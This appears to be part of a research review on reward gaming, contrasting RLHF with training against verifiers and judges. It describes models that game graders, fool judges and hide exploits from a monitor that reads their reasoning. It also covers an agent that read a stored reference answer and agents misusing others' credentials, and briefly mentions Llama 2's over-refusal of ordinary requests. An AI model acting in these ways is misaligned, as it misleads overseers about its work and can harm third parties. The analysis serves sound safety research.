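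Rare successes matter more in RLVR than rare labeling mistakes do in RLHF. Suppose a trick would pass on every problem in a set of 1,000, but the model tries it only once in 10,000 attempts. Ten passes through the set, with 16 answers per problem each time, give 160,000 attempts and about 16 successes. Each of them then gets a strong push. GRPO, the algorithm in many of these studies, sets the training signal for an answer by comparing it with its group:

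signal = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If one answer in 16 passes, its signal is 0.94/0.24, or about 3.9. If eight pass, each gets a signal of 1, so a lone success counts almost four times as much as one of eight. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the two signals to 0.94 and 0.5. The large signal for rare successes is also how a model learns to solve hard problems, since a rare honest solution gets the same signal as a rare exploit.

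Greater capability probably makes reward gaming worse, up to a point. According to the forum post, many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, and the effect of further improvement is an open question. A fixed verifier may also miss more errors as the model improves. In one test outside reinforcement learning, cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. In the 2022 RLHF simulations, by contrast, a larger language model overoptimized no more than a smaller one, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

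Capability alone doesn't predict how much a model will cheat, however, because a better model also solves more tasks honestly and has less need to cheat. The outside ranking of released models fits poorly with a simple rule that stronger models cheat more. Small models also don't always find the available exploits. In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two.

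### Four predictions from the RLHF record

The earlier record suggests four predictions about verifiers. Nearly every length fix shortened answers, so a first patch should reduce the exploit it targets. Larger reward models and ensembles mostly delayed the decline in quality, so the patch's benefit should shrink as optimization gets stronger. A length penalty made one model overconfident, so a model should start exploiting another weakness once one is patched. And 25 reward models could not prevent habits that they all rewarded, so several judges should fail together where they share an error.

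| Prediction | When a program checks | When a language model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The first fix cuts the targeted exploit | Supported: exploits of graders for agents fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Supported: false passes fell from 655 to 42 per run |
| The gain weakens under stronger optimization | Untested | Supported by one small experiment: accuracy rose, then collapsed |
| Pressure moves to another weakness | Untested in training | Supported in part: repaired judges accepted new strings |
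| Judges fail together where they share an error | Untested | Supported: one model's phrases fooled most of four evaluators |

The evidence for the first prediction is the strongest. Gupta and Joshi report that hardening the graders for a set of agent tasks cut the rate of exploits by almost 90%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. But this was measured on finished models, not on models in training. A lower exploit rate also doesn't guarantee a better model. Replacing leaky tests with thorough ones on short Python problems removed a lot of false reward but barely changed performance on new problems.

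Testing the second prediction would require patching a program and then training against it at several strengths, well past the point where the old exploit appeared. No study in the report's verifier evidence does this, and the nearest results point against the prediction. The stricter puzzle check kept the training reward and the true reward together for as long as the researchers trained, and the leaky Python tests did no more damage after 800 steps than at the start. Judges have done worse. The ensemble of four evaluators raised accuracy at first but did not prevent a later collapse. A stronger judge can do better for a while. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

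That medical experiment also bears on the third prediction, because the training goal was flawed even though the judge was sound. Other judges, which did not use the scoring rubric, still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. In a separate study, models exploited ordinary judges of every size. When researchers substituted judges that reason before they answer, the trained model's outputs fooled the "gold" judge meant to measure true quality, and the model won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

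Training against exploits can also lead a model to hide them. The forum post describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model stopped mentioning its exploits but used them only slightly less often. In Anthropic's tests, two models that had stopped cheating on familiar training problems still cheated on at least half of the impossible ones. This looks more like a fix that left other exploits in place than one that created them. By contrast, Meta's researchers reported no further exploits after they added a style check to their phone benchmark, though they published no rates.

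None of these studies removes one exploit from a program, continues training and counts the others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* shows why the choice of what to count matters. Its models that padded their explanations listed more reasons but used a normal number of words, so an engineer watching for the long answers associated with RLHF would have missed the padding. One of these models also padded its explanations when tested on 14 public access-control policies, but its overall score did not show the change.

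The fourth prediction is the least surprising, since a language model that judges answers is itself a learned reward. Statistical methods that account for judges' overlapping errors may help. One improved on majority voting on most benchmarks, but another study found that such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Researchers have not tested these methods in reinforcement learning. Two sets of unit tests could also miss the same errors, particularly if the same person or model wrote both, but no comparable training experiment has tested this.

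The pattern in the table favors the first view for judges and leaves the question open for programs. This should somewhat reassure engineers whose tasks have exact answers, but it is less reassuring for those who train agents, because their verifiers often combine a program with a judge.

### How much one record can support

RLHF is a single historical case, so we can't tell from it alone which of its features produced the results. Lambert's essay on o3 adds an older case, reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots. A boat in a racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, and a simulated cheetah cartwheeled instead of running. The older case supports the general mechanism, but Lambert argues that the consequences differed in each era. Even if the cause is the same, the same proportion of fixes may not last with verifiers.

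In RLHF, engineers reduced length bias quickly because they could count tokens, though some overcorrected. Flattery was much harder to remove because recognizing it depended on whether the user was right. Verifier exploits divide along similar lines. Overwriting the grader is easy to recognize, and a rule can forbid it. It takes judgment to detect code that looks like a reasonable attempt but passes the tests without solving the task. In Gupta and Joshi's study of synthetic coding cheats, showing a language-model detector ten attempts together raised its average detection score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For cheats that depended on the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. Length bias may therefore be the better guide to exploits like overwriting the grader, and flattery the better guide to code that only appears to solve the task.

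In both fields, researchers have mostly evaluated their own fixes. This probably makes the first prediction look stronger than it is, because a method that failed to reduce its target is less likely to be published. The re-tests of RLHF fixes came mainly from one group, which had a competing method and found that its own method also failed in some settings. Verifier researchers have begun to guard against this problem. The study of leaky Python tests followed a plan written before the data came in, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports five planned attempts to explain the size of the damage, regardless of how they turned out.

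Most of the training evidence also comes from small models in one family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Alibaba's Qwen models, and few use models above 32 billion parameters. These studies could understate reward gaming, because a small model may be too weak to discover an exploit that a larger one would find, or overstate it, because researchers often plant loopholes that are easier to find than natural ones.

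Higher scores in some Qwen results are also poor evidence that the reward taught the model what it was supposed to teach. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a standard math test by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The finding that a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement raised the same doubt about score gains.

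There is also no training study of verifiers for long agent tasks, the case that matters most to the pessimists. Gupta and Joshi found audits of these verifiers, but no experiment that trains a model against one and measures the effect of the verifier's errors.

### Failure or adequate control

What the earlier record predicts depends partly on how one judges RLHF itself. The case that it failed is straightforward. After five years of work on reward gaming, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered hundreds of millions of users, although expert testers had noticed something was off. Newer reward models scored long correct answers below short wrong ones. Developers also gamed the measures meant to keep them honest. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, a ranking earned by a special version that gave long, enthusiastic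 answers full of emoji. The version Meta released to the public later placed far down the ranking.

The argument that reward gaming was adequately controlled is that people still got useful assistants. Lambert gives the example of Llama 2 Chat, which in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, an ordinary command that stops a program. Critics blamed RLHF, but Lambert attributes the refusals to an overly cautious period of development, and the complaint faded quickly. The benchmark AlpacaEval adopted a length correction after small models got implausible scores. The developers of Olmo 3 chose a version with better math and coding results over versions that did better with automated chat judges. In the open Tülu 3 recipe, preference training improved math, coding and instruction-following along with style. Lambert concludes that RLHF got its bad reputation from style failures,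 but that the same tools, used carefully, are now central to training.

Both readings are defensible because they use different standards. Almost no RLHF fix has removed a bias without leaving another problem in its place. Most of them have still improved the product, with remaining faults that users can tolerate and engineers can reverse. The GPT-4o release was a failure, but OpenAI undid it within days.

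The second standard is sensible for a chat assistant, but it depended on the faults being mild, visible and reversible. Agents' exploits often lack at least one of these properties. Sakana AI built an agent to speed up GPU code, and the agent wrote a program that read the correct answer the reference program had left in memory. According to the forum post, the company missed this and outside researchers found it only after the release. A faked speedup is easy to withdraw, but restoring an older model doesn't undo the damage when an agent uses another person's access token or breaks into another company's systems.

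The exploit rate therefore has to be much lower to count as control. A rate of 0.8% would be excellent for padded answers, but an agent that does 100 independent tasks at that rate has a 55% chance of at least one exploit, compared with nearly 100% at the earlier 6.5%. If the exploit is a hard-coded test case, a reviewer can probably catch it. If it can involve someone else's credentials, a fix that worked as well as the best RLHF fixes would still leave too much risk, and engineers would need to limit what the agent can access as well as what its training rewards.
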